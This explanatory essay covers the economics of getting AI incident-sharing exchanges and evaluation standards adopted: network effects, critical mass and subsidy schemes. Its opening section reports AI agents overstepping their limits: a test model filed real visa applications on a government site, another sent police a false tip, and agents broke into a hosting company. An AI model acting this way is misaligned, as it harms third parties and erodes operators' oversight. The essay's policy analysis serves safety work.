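# Reaching Critical Mass in the Adoption of Shared AI Safety Infrastructure

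## What shared AI safety infrastructure is and why adoption can stall

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of the systems, rules and tools that many organisations use in common to find, report or measure AI risks. Examples include a channel for AI companies to tell one another about failures and an agreed method of testing AI models. Much of this infrastructure is of little use until many organisations adopt it. Economists use the term network effect for the way a system becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. Where the effect is strong, a network has a critical mass, the level of adoption above which it keeps growing unaided and below which it shrinks. A safety system can therefore fail to spread even when widespread adoption would benefit every potential user. Payment cards and electronic health records faced the same problem.

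### An incident exchange and an evaluation standard

Incident sharing means giving other organisations reports of AI failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) so that they can learn from them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had set a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, but any other company that tests its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on mock websites would want to know about the incident.

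Members of an exchange need a shared definition of what to report, or they will file different things under the same name. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies published one in their voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's oversight. If an attacker steered the agent, the event does not count. A control near miss stops short of an incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

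The obvious members of a confidential exchange are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Outside testers and firms that deploy agents could also join. Membership mostly takes staff time. The federal practices include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agent did and analysing the root cause, and the member would then write all this up for its competitors. Members also take a legal risk, because a candid account of what failed and when the engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as other developers. In return, each member gets the others' reports. Hoefer points out that people outside the companies also benefit. Evaluators get real behaviour to test for, and insurers get a better idea of which controls reduce risk.

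No such exchange is in general use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, said so in August 2026, when more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Existing legal duties do not ensure that developers share what they learn from incidents. After agents from the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Californian officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons across the industry. Outside researchers' findings do not always reach the affected developers either. *General-Purpose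 AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) observes that many researchers who find a flaw never report it, and that others tell only one developer when the flaw affects several.

A common evaluation standard is an agreed way to test AI models and report the results, so that readers can compare results from different testers. Developers run the test or let others run it. Evaluators, such as government institutes and commercial testing firms, build their tools around it, and insurers, buyers and regulators read the results. A developer pays for the engineering work and for the testers' access to its model, and it risks an unflattering comparison with a competitor. In return, it can test once and show the same result to insurers, buyers and regulators. An evaluator has to give up its own method, which may have taken years to build, but gets results it can compare with those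 of other evaluators.

Work on such a standard is at an early stage. A network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hoped to establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and did not seek to mandate requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

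### How value grows with membership

An exchange has a direct network effect because each new member adds reports that every existing member can read. If ten members each file five reports a year, each member can read 45 reports from others, and an eleventh member raises that to 50. The count probably understates the gain, because a single strange event looks like an edge case, while a body of reports, Hoefer argues, can show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours rarely progress towards harm. A larger exchange also better protects the anonymity of those who report. In an exchange of three companies, a reader knows that an anonymous report came from one of two competitors, but among thirty the source is much harder to guess. The benefit must level off at some point, because members learn little from the hundredth account of the same failure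 and somebody still has to sort through it.

An evaluation standard gains much of its value through groups other than the developers who use it. When more developers use a test, evaluators have reason to train staff for it, insurers get enough results to price coverage, and regulators can cite the test in a rule instead of inventing their own. This makes the test more useful to the next developer. The process also works in reverse. An insurer that receives three results from three versions of a test will ignore them, and the developers then have no reason to keep producing them.

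Some of the demand already exists. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want third-party evidence about AI products. It also cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The British Standards Institution cited that survey while launching assessments that it sells, so the figure deserves some caution. Many incompatible certificates would also satisfy the demand for outside evidence, so it is not yet demand for a common standard.

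### Coordination failure, free riding and private cost

Firms stay out of shared systems for different reasons that look alike to outsiders. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose ten developers could join an exchange. Membership costs each firm $900,000 a year, and a member gets $200,000 a year in value from each fellow member whose reports it reads.

If only members can read the reports, joining costs a firm $900,000 and brings it $800,000 when four others join or $1 million when five do, so a firm joins only if it expects at least five others to join. All ten firms would come out $900,000 ahead if they all joined, but none joins if each expects the rest to stay out, which is called a coordination failure. The firms hold back because of strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other potential adopters will do. A credible sign that five others will join would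 be enough to persuade a firm to join.

If the exchange instead publishes its lessons to everyone, a firm outside gets the same $200,000 per member as a firm inside. When the nine other firms have joined, the tenth gets $1.8 million of benefit without joining, and joining would leave it $900,000 worse off. It therefore stays out even though the others have joined. This is called free riding, which means taking the benefit of a shared system while contributing little or nothing to it. If all ten firms reason this way, the exchange has nothing to publish.

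A private cost can keep a firm from joining whatever the other firms do. In the example of members-only reports, suppose a firm that writes down its failures can expect to lose $2 million a year through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Even if nine others had joined, membership would cost it $2.9 million in total and bring $1.8 million in benefits.

| Obstacle | Sign by which to recognise it | Kind of remedy |
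|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | The firm stays out of a small network and joins once enough others have committed | Assurance about the others: conditional pledges, guarantees, payments to the first members |
| Free riding | The firm uses the results but does not contribute, even when most others do | Benefits that depend on contributing, or a duty to contribute |
| Private cost | The firm stays out of a well-attended network, and its objections concern its own exposure | A lower cost: confidentiality, limits on liability, clearer law |

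A firm's stated reasons are weak evidence, because a free rider can easily say "We would join if the others did" and has an incentive to do so. A firm can also face more than one obstacle at once. If lawsuits and lost reputation cost the firm $400,000 a year instead of $2 million, it would still join, but only if seven others had joined rather than five. Limiting liability could then partly substitute for recruiting members.

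Companies appear to have much to lose from sharing incidents. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the delay. US officials seem to accept that legal exposure deters companies from reporting incidents. In November 2026 a White House task force asked agencies to limit liability for security incidents for twelve months so that AI companies would report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story based on an unnamed official.

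Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than companies fear. Some in the industry have asked for more certainty that competitors may work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements by current and former US antitrust officials, who mostly doubt that an exemption is necessary. It also cites a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An incident exchange is fairly similar to that kind of sharing, but an agreement on the pace of development or on release dates is different, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies could make one.

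### Mengesha's coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a reason to expect even well-meaning companies to underinvest in crisis response. Frontier developers have written policies that set the capability levels at which they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Those policies concentrate on prevention. The coordination gap is the lack of a settled plan for what developers, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention fails.

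Preparation benefits everyone a crisis would hit, but the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow deployment or keep standby capacity. Each company weighs its small share of the benefit against the full burden of its own preparation, so it invests less than would be best for all. Mengesha adds that written triggers for action take away room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Warning indicators also need constant upkeep. Without it, they decay into periodic check-ins, which makes further investment look even less worthwhile.

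This is mainly an argument about free riding, because the benefits are spread widely while the burdens fall on a few. A company that gives up bargaining room bears that loss itself, however many others do the same. Mengesha also names coordination failure, which the proposed remedy, a public registry, would address directly. Developers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file in advance what they would do in given scenarios, so that each could see what the others intend. To discourage free riding, the registry could reward good plans with access to public computing resources and make companies forfeit a bond if they failed to act.

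The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how much companies underinvest. Its experimental support comes from climate games, in which cooperative investment collapsed when players were uncertain about the catastrophic threshold. It applies only partly to an incident exchange, because an exchange can withhold its reports from non-members, while nobody can exclude a company from the benefits of a well-managed crisis. Withholding reports turns free riding into a coordination problem, which is easier to manage because a network past its critical mass needs no further intervention. But the lessons then never reach non-members, including some that may need them most.

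### Where critical mass matters

Asking what the first adopter of a system gets if nobody else adopts it helps show whether the system has a critical mass problem.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports, is useful even to its first reader. More entries make it better, but it does not need developers' consent, so no developer can stall it by staying away. Its coverage is limited because near misses seldom become news. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine that near misses are the most valuable reports, because when an agent probes a boundary and fails, other organisations with similar systems do not learn of it. A confidential exchange could hold such reports, but only if developers submit them, and its first member would see only what it had submitted itself.

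An evaluation standard falls somewhere in between. One institute can run the same test on every model sold to the public and publish a comparable table without anyone's agreement. But it needs the cooperation of developers to test unreleased models, and of other testers if their results have to match its own.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction across a wider set of systems. Oversight layers, which let a person step in and block an agent's action, and rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done, help even the first company that installs them. But a protocol for communication between agents is useless unless both sides use it, and an agent's ID is useless unless the other party can recognise it. The paper's claim that network effects are likely to be crucial for adoption covers only infrastructure that requires several parties to coordinate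 in this way. Chan and colleagues infer that creators with an existing network will have the advantage and that a smaller player may lose even with a better product. Their example is Google, which brought in a number of large enterprises when it introduced its own agent protocol, though a single launch is weak evidence for the argument.

The obstacle in that argument is coordination failure. For incident reporting, the same paper identifies a different obstacle, which is that a company can harm its own reputation by being associated with unsafe agents. It suggests confidential reporting like that used in aviation. The difference matters to funders because paying the first adopters may get a protocol going, but it will not persuade a company that fears this harm to report its incidents unless the payment covers the damage.

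Network effects can also cause lock-in, in which people keep using an inferior standard because no user gains by being the only one to leave. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. Any network can announce a route it does not have. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally sent out false routing information and brought the site down worldwide, yet adoption of a verifiable version has been slow. Dominant companies may even profit from incompatibility, since an ID system that does not recognise competitors' IDs is less useful but shuts them out. Anyone who pushes a safety standard past its critical mass should therefore be fairly sure that it is sound, or build in a way to update it.

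## How to find the critical mass of a network

The critical mass of a network is easiest to find when all the potential members are alike, as in the earlier example of a members-only incident exchange with ten identical developers. To use rounder numbers, suppose membership costs each developer $6 million a year, and each other member's reports are worth $1 million a year to it. In an exchange of k members, each member's net benefit is then (k − 1) − 6 = k − 7 million dollars a year.

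A firm that joins alone loses 6, while a member of a full exchange gains 3 and would get zero if it left. Nobody joining and everybody joining are therefore both equilibria, because in either case no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. Members break even when there are seven of them. With six members, each loses 1 a year and has a reason to leave, but with eight, each gains 1 and the two firms still outside would gain by joining.

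The firms may have to decide before they know how many others will join. A firm that gives each of the other nine a probability p of joining expects to receive 9p, so joining is worthwhile only if p is more than two-thirds. A firm that thinks p is one-half expects 4.5 and stays out.

### When adopters differ

Real developers differ in how much they want an exchange, and some would join much earlier than others. Weber (2016), in *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, models a population of this kind. Each potential user has an affinity A, which is the value it would get from the service if nobody else used it. The user joins if

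A − (c − u) + e·x > 0

where c is the cost, u is any subsidy, x is the share of the population already in, and e is the strength of the network effect (the extra value to a user when everyone has joined). Weber assumes that adoption rises whenever the share of users who would want to be in is larger than the share who are in, and falls whenever it is smaller.

Take affinities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cost of 1.2, a network effect of 1.5 and no subsidy. Even the keenest user has an affinity of only 1, which is less than the cost, so nobody joins an empty network. Once a share x has joined, the users who want to be in are those with an affinity above 1.2 − 1.5x. Because affinities are spread evenly, these users make up a share 1 − (1.2 − 1.5x) of the population, which is 1.5x − 0.2. (Below about 13 per cent adoption this formula gives a negative number, meaning that nobody wants to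 be in, and from 80 per cent upwards everybody does.) The network stands still where the share that wants to be in equals the share that is in:

1.5x − 0.2 = x, so x = 0.4

With c and e left as letters, the same step gives x = (c − 1)/(e − 1). The balance at 40 per cent is unstable. Suppose that all users reconsider once a year:

| Year | Starting at 30% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
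| 1 | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 40% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The critical mass is 40 per cent, because the network shrinks to nothing below that level and grows until everyone has joined above it. The outcomes at 0 and 100 per cent are stable, since the network returns to them after a small disturbance. In Weber's own version, users reconsider at different times, which slows the change but doesn't move the threshold.

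The critical mass is quite sensitive to both the cost and the network effect. If the cost rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the critical mass rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and if the cost falls to 1.1, the critical mass falls to 20 per cent. If the network effect is 1.4 instead of 1.5, the critical mass is 50 per cent, and if it is 1.6, the critical mass is about 33 per cent.

With affinities spread this way, a threshold exists only when the cost is more than 1 and less than e. If the cost is below 1, the keenest users join an empty network, and the rest follow as long as e is larger than the cost. If the cost is above both 1 and e, the network shrinks from any size. Weber points out that a temporary subsidy cannot change final adoption in either case, because the network can settle at only one level. A funder should therefore check that a threshold exists before trying to find it.

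The all-or-nothing result comes from the even spread of affinities. Weber also works through a case where affinities follow a bell curve, with a few enthusiasts at one end. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, a cost of 2 and a network effect of 4, the critical mass is 50 per cent and adoption settles at about 3 or 97 per cent. So an exchange could keep a few enthusiastic members for years and still be stuck far below its critical mass.

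### How the idea developed

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out most of this logic in 1974 while studying how a telephone company might launch a video-calling service. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) reprints the paper with a commentary. In Rohlfs's simplest case, a subscriber will pay up to w·f, where w varies from person to person and f is the share of the population on the network. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the least keen subscriber in a network of share f has a w of 100(1 − f), so the network is in balance when the price equals 100·f·(1 − f).

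At a price of 16, this happens at two sizes, 20 per cent and 80 per cent. A network below 20 per cent shrinks to nothing, and one above it grows to 80. At a price of 21 the two sizes are 30 and 70 per cent, so a more expensive service needs more users to start growing and ends up with fewer. Above a price of 25 no network survives. Schmalensee notes that this is odd, since three-quarters of the population would pay more than 25 if everybody subscribed. But the other quarter would cancel, making the service worth less to those who remained, so more of them would cancel too.

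Rohlfs also separated two questions that a planner can easily confuse: whether a network could cover its costs once it was large, and whether it could grow to that size from nothing. One way to start is to give the service free to a selected group for a limited time, but if the group is too small, demand eventually falls back to zero, which is why Rohlfs wrote that "Half measures are worse than useless." Oren and Smith (1981), in *Critical Mass and Tariff Structure in Electronic Communications Markets*, later modelled how the structure of prices affects the critical mass and the final size of the network. An exchange that can charge either a flat fee or by use faces a similar choice.

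Rohlfs's subscribers rented their equipment and could cancel at any time, so they had little need to guess how large the network would become. Schmalensee contrasts them with buyers of fax machines and video recorders, who were stuck with their purchase if they guessed wrong. A developer in an incident exchange is somewhere in between, because it can resign but cannot take back the failures it has already described to competitors. It therefore has more need than Rohlfs's subscribers did to predict how large the exchange will become.

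In the late 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter applied the idea well beyond communications. Krauth's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists seminar attendance, applause, jaywalking and bank runs among Schelling's applications. Schelling's main finding was that the same people with the same preferences may settle at more than one level of participation.

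*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person gains more than they lose by acting. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 acts first, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, one person acts and nobody follows. The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by 0.01, so a planner who knew only how willing developers were on average could not tell whether a network would reach all of them or stall at its first member.

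Other sociologists used the term critical mass for people instead of a level of adoption. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) uses it for a small subset of a group that behaves differently from the group's typical member. What this subset can achieve depends on how contributions turn into results. If each contribution adds less than the one before, the subset tends to provide some of the benefit while everyone else enjoys it without contributing. If early contributions achieve little and later ones achieve more, the subset can make the early contributions and set off much wider participation. An incident exchange probably follows the second pattern at first and the first pattern later, since its first few reports are of little use and the value of further ones eventually levels off. A founding group could therefore get an exchange through its difficult start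 and then run into free riding.

*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) found that the effect of group size depends on the cost of the shared good, contrary to the common belief that large groups are worse at acting together. Larger groups act less when the cost rises with the number of people who enjoy the good. They act more when the cost hardly changes, because they have more resources and are more likely to contain a few members with both a strong interest and the means to start. Much of the cost of an exchange, such as the secure system and the legal agreements, barely depends on the number of readers. By this argument, inviting more firms improves the odds of finding the few that would start it, though every extra reader also adds to the risk of a leak.

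Economists also define critical mass in different ways. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) defines it as the smallest network that can last at some price. In Rohlfs's example this is 50 per cent, which is sustainable only at a price of 25. At a price of 16, the organisers need to get past 20 per cent, and the network then settles at 80 per cent. Here, critical mass means the 20 per cent threshold. A planner who aimed for 50 per cent at that price would recruit far more members than necessary.

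Economides and Himmelberg also found that the smallest lasting network is the same size under a monopoly as under perfect competition, even if the monopolist can influence what customers expect. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price also ends up with a smaller network than competing suppliers would. Appointing a single operator for an exchange would therefore not remove the start-up problem, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

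### When there are only a few large developers

Models that treat adoption as a share of a large population leave out who the adopters are. Weber calls this perhaps the most obvious deficiency of his own model. The omission matters a great deal for an exchange with ten possible members, because some developers run far more agents than others and have more incidents to report.

In a variation on the ten-developer example, one large developer's reports are worth 4 to every other member instead of 1. The cost is still 6 for everyone.

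| Members in total | Each ordinary member nets, without the large developer | Each ordinary member nets, with the large developer | The large developer nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | not possible | 6 | 3 |

The exchange still needs seven members if the large developer stays out, but if it joins, ordinary members break even at four members in total, and the next firm gains by joining. This makes the large developer an anchor member, a participant whose joining changes what many others expect or gain.

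But the anchor member has less to gain than anyone else. It cannot learn from its own reports, so it gets 1 from each of the others and needs six of them to break even, as before. In an exchange of four it loses 3 a year. If it leaves, the remaining three members lose 4 each and the exchange collapses. Four members are enough only if something keeps the large developer in until the seventh has joined. An organiser may therefore wait a long time for the most valuable member to volunteer.

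The order in which firms move can also decide the outcome, as Rohlfs warned. Suppose six ordinary developers have joined and each is losing 1 a year. If the large developer joins next, it breaks even and the other six gain 3 each. If two of the six resign first, the large developer would lose 2 by joining the remaining four, so it stays out and they leave too.

A very small group can sometimes sustain itself. If two developers build similar agents, each might value the other's reports at 7 and pay 6 to join an exchange of just the two of them, for a gain of 1. Rohlfs thought that a communications service might need only two or three users if they were "the right two or three people". Such a pair may not attract anyone else, however. A third developer that values each member's reports at 1 would pay 6 for reports worth 2 to it.

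An exchange can grow more easily among firms that care about one another's reports. Rohlfs showed that a service can take off inside one closely connected group while its overall adoption is still low, and Schmalensee sees the same approach in Facebook's launch through universities. An exchange could likewise begin with the developers of one kind of agent. It can be better to recruit the next-keenest firms before the keenest, because the keenest may join without help once a few others have. This could produce a larger network for the same effort, provided that the recruits do not leave before the keenest firms join.

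### Estimating the threshold before launch

With ten potential members, a planner can ask each firm which others would have to join before it would. Asking only how many others would miss the difference between an anchor member and an ordinary one. The planner needs an answer from every firm, because in Granovetter's example a single person made the difference between full participation and almost none. Firms that hope for a subsidy may give misleading answers, as free riders may, because they have reason to exaggerate how much persuading they need. Answers to factual questions, such as how many staff hours the last incident review took, are harder to distort.

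A pilot gives better evidence because the participants have used the service. Weber describes one for a fictional messaging app in a town of 1,000 people. All the residents get the app free for ten weeks. In the first week each resident can see a random tenth of the others, in the second week a fifth, and so on until everyone can see everyone. The residents rate the app at the start and after every week. The rise in the ratings as more people become visible gives an estimate of e, and the rest of each person's rating gives an estimate of that person's affinity. In Weber's simulations the true threshold was 50 per cent, and the estimates ranged from 49.7 to 50.0 per cent, even with fairly noisy ratings.

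This is less reassuring than it looks, because Weber generated the ratings from the same model he then used to analyse them, and he had 1,000 participants. An exchange could copy the design by giving developers access to a random tenth of an archive of old incidents, then a fifth, and asking each time what the access is worth to them. But with ten participants, the typical error in e is ten times as large as with 1,000.

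In the 40 per cent example, with the least noisy ratings Weber tried, an error of typical size could move the estimated threshold down to about 33 per cent or up to about 52 per cent. With his noisiest ratings, it could lower the estimate to 21 per cent or make the network effect look so weak that no threshold exists. These figures treat the cost as known. Weber adds that such a trial is expensive and hard to synchronise, and that the information may not be worth the price.

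Staged entry lets the organiser look for the critical mass during the launch. The organiser admits a first group at a low fee, raises the fee as membership grows, and watches who joins and who leaves. Rohlfs discussed this kind of rising price as a way to start a service, with the advantage that users select themselves. Membership while fees are low is weak evidence that the network has passed its critical mass, because a low fee lowers that threshold. If firms apply without prompting and few leave once the fee reaches its normal level, the network is probably past its critical mass. Raising the fee could push a fragile network below its critical mass, so the organiser should be ready to lower the fee again quickly.

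Network effects can be hard to measure even in hindsight. Economides and Himmelberg studied the US fax market, where the average price of a machine fell from more than $2,000 in the early 1980s to about $250 in 1987. Demand grew by about 20 per cent a year in the first half of the decade, then more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. They tried to estimate how much of this surge came from the rising number of other fax owners. Their theory assumed that each additional machine adds no more value than the one before, but most of their estimates implied that it adds far more. They called these results "somewhat troubling", and another version of the calculation gave a considerably smaller effect in the same direction. They had only 14 or 15 yearly observations, and the organiser of a new network has none before launch.

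The critical mass depends heavily on how the value of the network rises with adoption. Weber's basic model assumes a straight line, and he considers curves in an appendix. With the cost still at 1.2 and the network effect at 1.5, a full network is worth the same in each case. The critical mass is 40 per cent with a straight line, but about 2 per cent if value rises with the square root of adoption, because the first members then contribute most of the value. If value rises with the square of adoption, the critical mass is about 83 per cent, because the network is of little use until most people have joined. Asking people only what a full network would be worth to them is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases.

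Underestimating the critical mass does more damage than overestimating it. For example, an organiser might stop recruiting for the ten-developer exchange at seven members, believing that it breaks even there, when the true cost of membership is 7 instead of 6. Each member then loses 1 a year, and members start to leave after the organiser has paid for nearly all the work of building the exchange. Recruiting one or two more members would have avoided this, though the resources required would depend on how hard each was to recruit.

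## Subsidies: how large, for whom and for how long

Organisers may have to pay some firms to get a network past its critical mass. Economists most often recommend subsidies for another purpose, to encourage activities that benefit people who do not pay for them. A household that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions helps everyone else but considers only its own costs, and a subsidy equal to the benefit it ignores would correct this. Such a subsidy has to continue for as long as the benefit does. Weber gives an example with no network effect, in which half the population wants a service at its normal price. If a funder makes the service free, adoption climbs towards 100 per cent, but it falls back to 50 per cent after the subsidy ends, however long it lasted.

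A subsidy meant to fix a coordination failure has to change what firms expect one another to do. In the exchange of ten identical developers, membership costs $6 million a year and each other member's reports are worth $1 million a year, so every firm gains $3 million a year if all ten join. Firms will stay in a full exchange without a subsidy if they expect the others to stay, so the payments can end once the firms have seen one another join. The organiser should still avoid having every membership come up for renewal on the day the payments end, because each firm would then have to guess again what the rest will do.

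An incident exchange also benefits outsiders, so a funder may want more reports than members would supply for their own benefit. If so, the funder has to keep paying for the extra reports.

### Divide and conquer

Suppose a funder wants to be sure that all ten developers join, even if each fears that nobody else will. Paying every developer its full cost would guarantee this, at a total of 60. A divide-and-conquer subsidy is much cheaper. The funder puts the developers in an order and pays each one enough that it would join even if only those before it did.

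| Place in the order | Value of reports from earlier firms | Payment needed | Net gain once all ten have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The payments total 21. They leave each of the first seven firms indifferent between joining and not joining, so a real funder would pay each slightly more. The last three firms gain 1, 2 and 3 even if nobody joins after them. A funder that could charge them those amounts would recover 6, for a net cost of 15.

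*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examined what happens when the payer cannot choose which equilibrium the others settle on, or cannot offer them different contracts. In this example, requiring the same payment for every firm raises the cost from 21 to 60. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2004) found that the cheapest way to get identical workers to put effort into a joint project is to reward them unequally.

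Competing developers may well object to unequal treatment. The funder can address this by publishing a schedule that pays 6 to the first firm to sign, 5 to the second and so on. Every firm then has the same offer and a reason to sign early, but the funder no longer controls the order in which firms sign.

When firms differ, the total subsidy depends on their order, and Bernstein and Winter (2012), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, worked out which order is cheapest. In the variation with an anchor member, one large developer's reports are worth 4 to each other member. If the large developer comes last, the funder still pays 21. If it comes first, the funder pays only 9. The large developer gets 6, the next firm needs only 2 because it can count on those reports, the third needs 1, and the other seven need nothing.

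For a large class of such problems, Lester Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* recommends starting with the agents that have the lowest weight. Here a firm's weight is low if it gives the others much more than it gets from them. The large developer gives each ordinary member 4 and gets 1 back, so it goes first.

Paying the large developer 6 cuts the bill for the other nine from 21 to 3, which is a good deal if it would otherwise have stayed out, even if this gives the most money to the company that needs it least. The payment is much harder to justify if the company would have joined anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already planning a standards authority, so paying them to found one would achieve little. A funder could wait to see who joins unpaid and then pay only the remaining firms, but firms that expect this have a reason to delay joining.

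### Smaller payments for everyone

Divide and conquer protects the funder against the worst expectations firms could have. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, argues that firms cannot hold such pessimistic expectations if they are slightly unsure how good the project is. He uses a global game, a model Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, in which each player sees a slightly different signal of the payoff.

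Suppose membership of the exchange is worth x more to each firm than in the figures above, with x negative if it is worth less. Nobody knows x, but each firm makes its own estimate, which is slightly off. A firm that estimates x at well above 6 joins even if it expects to be alone. A firm with an estimate just below that level knows that some other firms probably have higher estimates, so it expects them to join and joins too. This brings in firms with slightly lower estimates, and so on.

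The same reasoning works upwards from the lowest estimates. A firm that estimates x at well below −3 stays out even if it expects the other nine to join, which discourages firms with slightly higher estimates. If the estimates are precise enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and every firm with an estimate above it joins.

A firm whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know whether its estimate is the highest of the ten, the lowest or somewhere in between. Each rank is equally likely, so it acts as if every number of other joiners from 0 to 9 were equally likely. On average it expects 4.5 others, whose reports would be worth 4.5. Heijmans's subsidy for each firm is therefore

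subsidy = cost − cut-off − average value of the others' reports

To make firms join whenever x is above 0, the funder pays each firm 6 − 0 − 4.5 = 1.5, or 15 in total.

A firm that expected to join alone would still expect to lose 4.5 after this payment. The payment works because each firm knows the others are getting it too. This makes the others more likely to join, which makes joining more attractive to each firm, and so on. Heijmans calls this the unraveling effect.

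Divide and conquer also has a net cost of 15 if the funder can charge the last three firms. The two totals always match when the firms are identical. Under divide and conquer, the later firm in each pair is certain that the earlier one will join. In the global game, each firm in the pair thinks the other has an even chance of joining. Both schemes therefore deduct 1 per pair from the combined membership cost of 60, and the exchange's 45 pairs bring the net cost to 15.

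The totals change when one of the ten firms is the large developer. An ordinary firm at the cut-off then expects reports worth 4 from the eight other ordinary firms and 2 from the large one. That covers its cost, so it needs no subsidy. The funder pays only the 1.5 that the large developer still needs. Divide and conquer costs 9, although a funder that could charge later firms for everything they gain from earlier ones would end up with a surplus of 12.

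*Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) also uses a global game but recommends paying some participants their full cost and the rest nothing. According to Heijmans, the money should go to those who matter most for success or have the least reason to take part. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, the project succeeds if enough investors join, and the payer knows that success is the best outcome. If a dollar raises the chance of success more when it goes to one investor than to another, the payer should cover that investor's full cost before paying the next.

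Heijmans assumes that the payer does not know whether the project is worth having. A firm that is paid its full cost joins even if its own estimate of the project's value is low, so the firm's judgement no longer protects the payer from funding a bad project. He therefore recommends paying every firm part of its cost.

An incident exchange is closer to the case that Sákovics and Steiner studied, because developers could almost certainly learn from one another's failures. That favours spending the money on a few important developers. It is much less clear which test should become the evaluation standard, so smaller payments make more sense there.

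### Backing the wrong system

Heijmans's model also gives an upper limit for the subsidy. An exchange that all ten firms join is worth having as long as x is above −3. A payment of 4.5 to each firm makes all ten join in every such case, and with a larger payment they would also join some exchanges that are not worth having. This limit leaves out benefits to outsiders. If each membership brought outsiders benefits worth 1, the limit would rise to 5.5.

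Heijmans, drawing on work by Robin Cowan, traces the dominance of light water reactors in nuclear power to the preference of one US Navy captain, Hyman Rickover, who drove their early development. He reports compelling evidence that two competing designs, both known to Rickover, were technically and economically better. An early government subsidy for one AI test could likewise make an inferior test dominant, because developers and evaluators would build their tools around it before anyone knew how well its scores predicted real behaviour. A funder can reduce this risk by paying for comparisons between tests before subsidising the adoption of one.

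### How well the assumptions fit frontier developers

Both schemes depend on firms knowing what the others have been offered. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise under some conditions when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and a firm that gets an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about the others' offers. A public grant programme can easily publish its terms, while a foundation that negotiates separately with each developer may lose the effect it is paying for.

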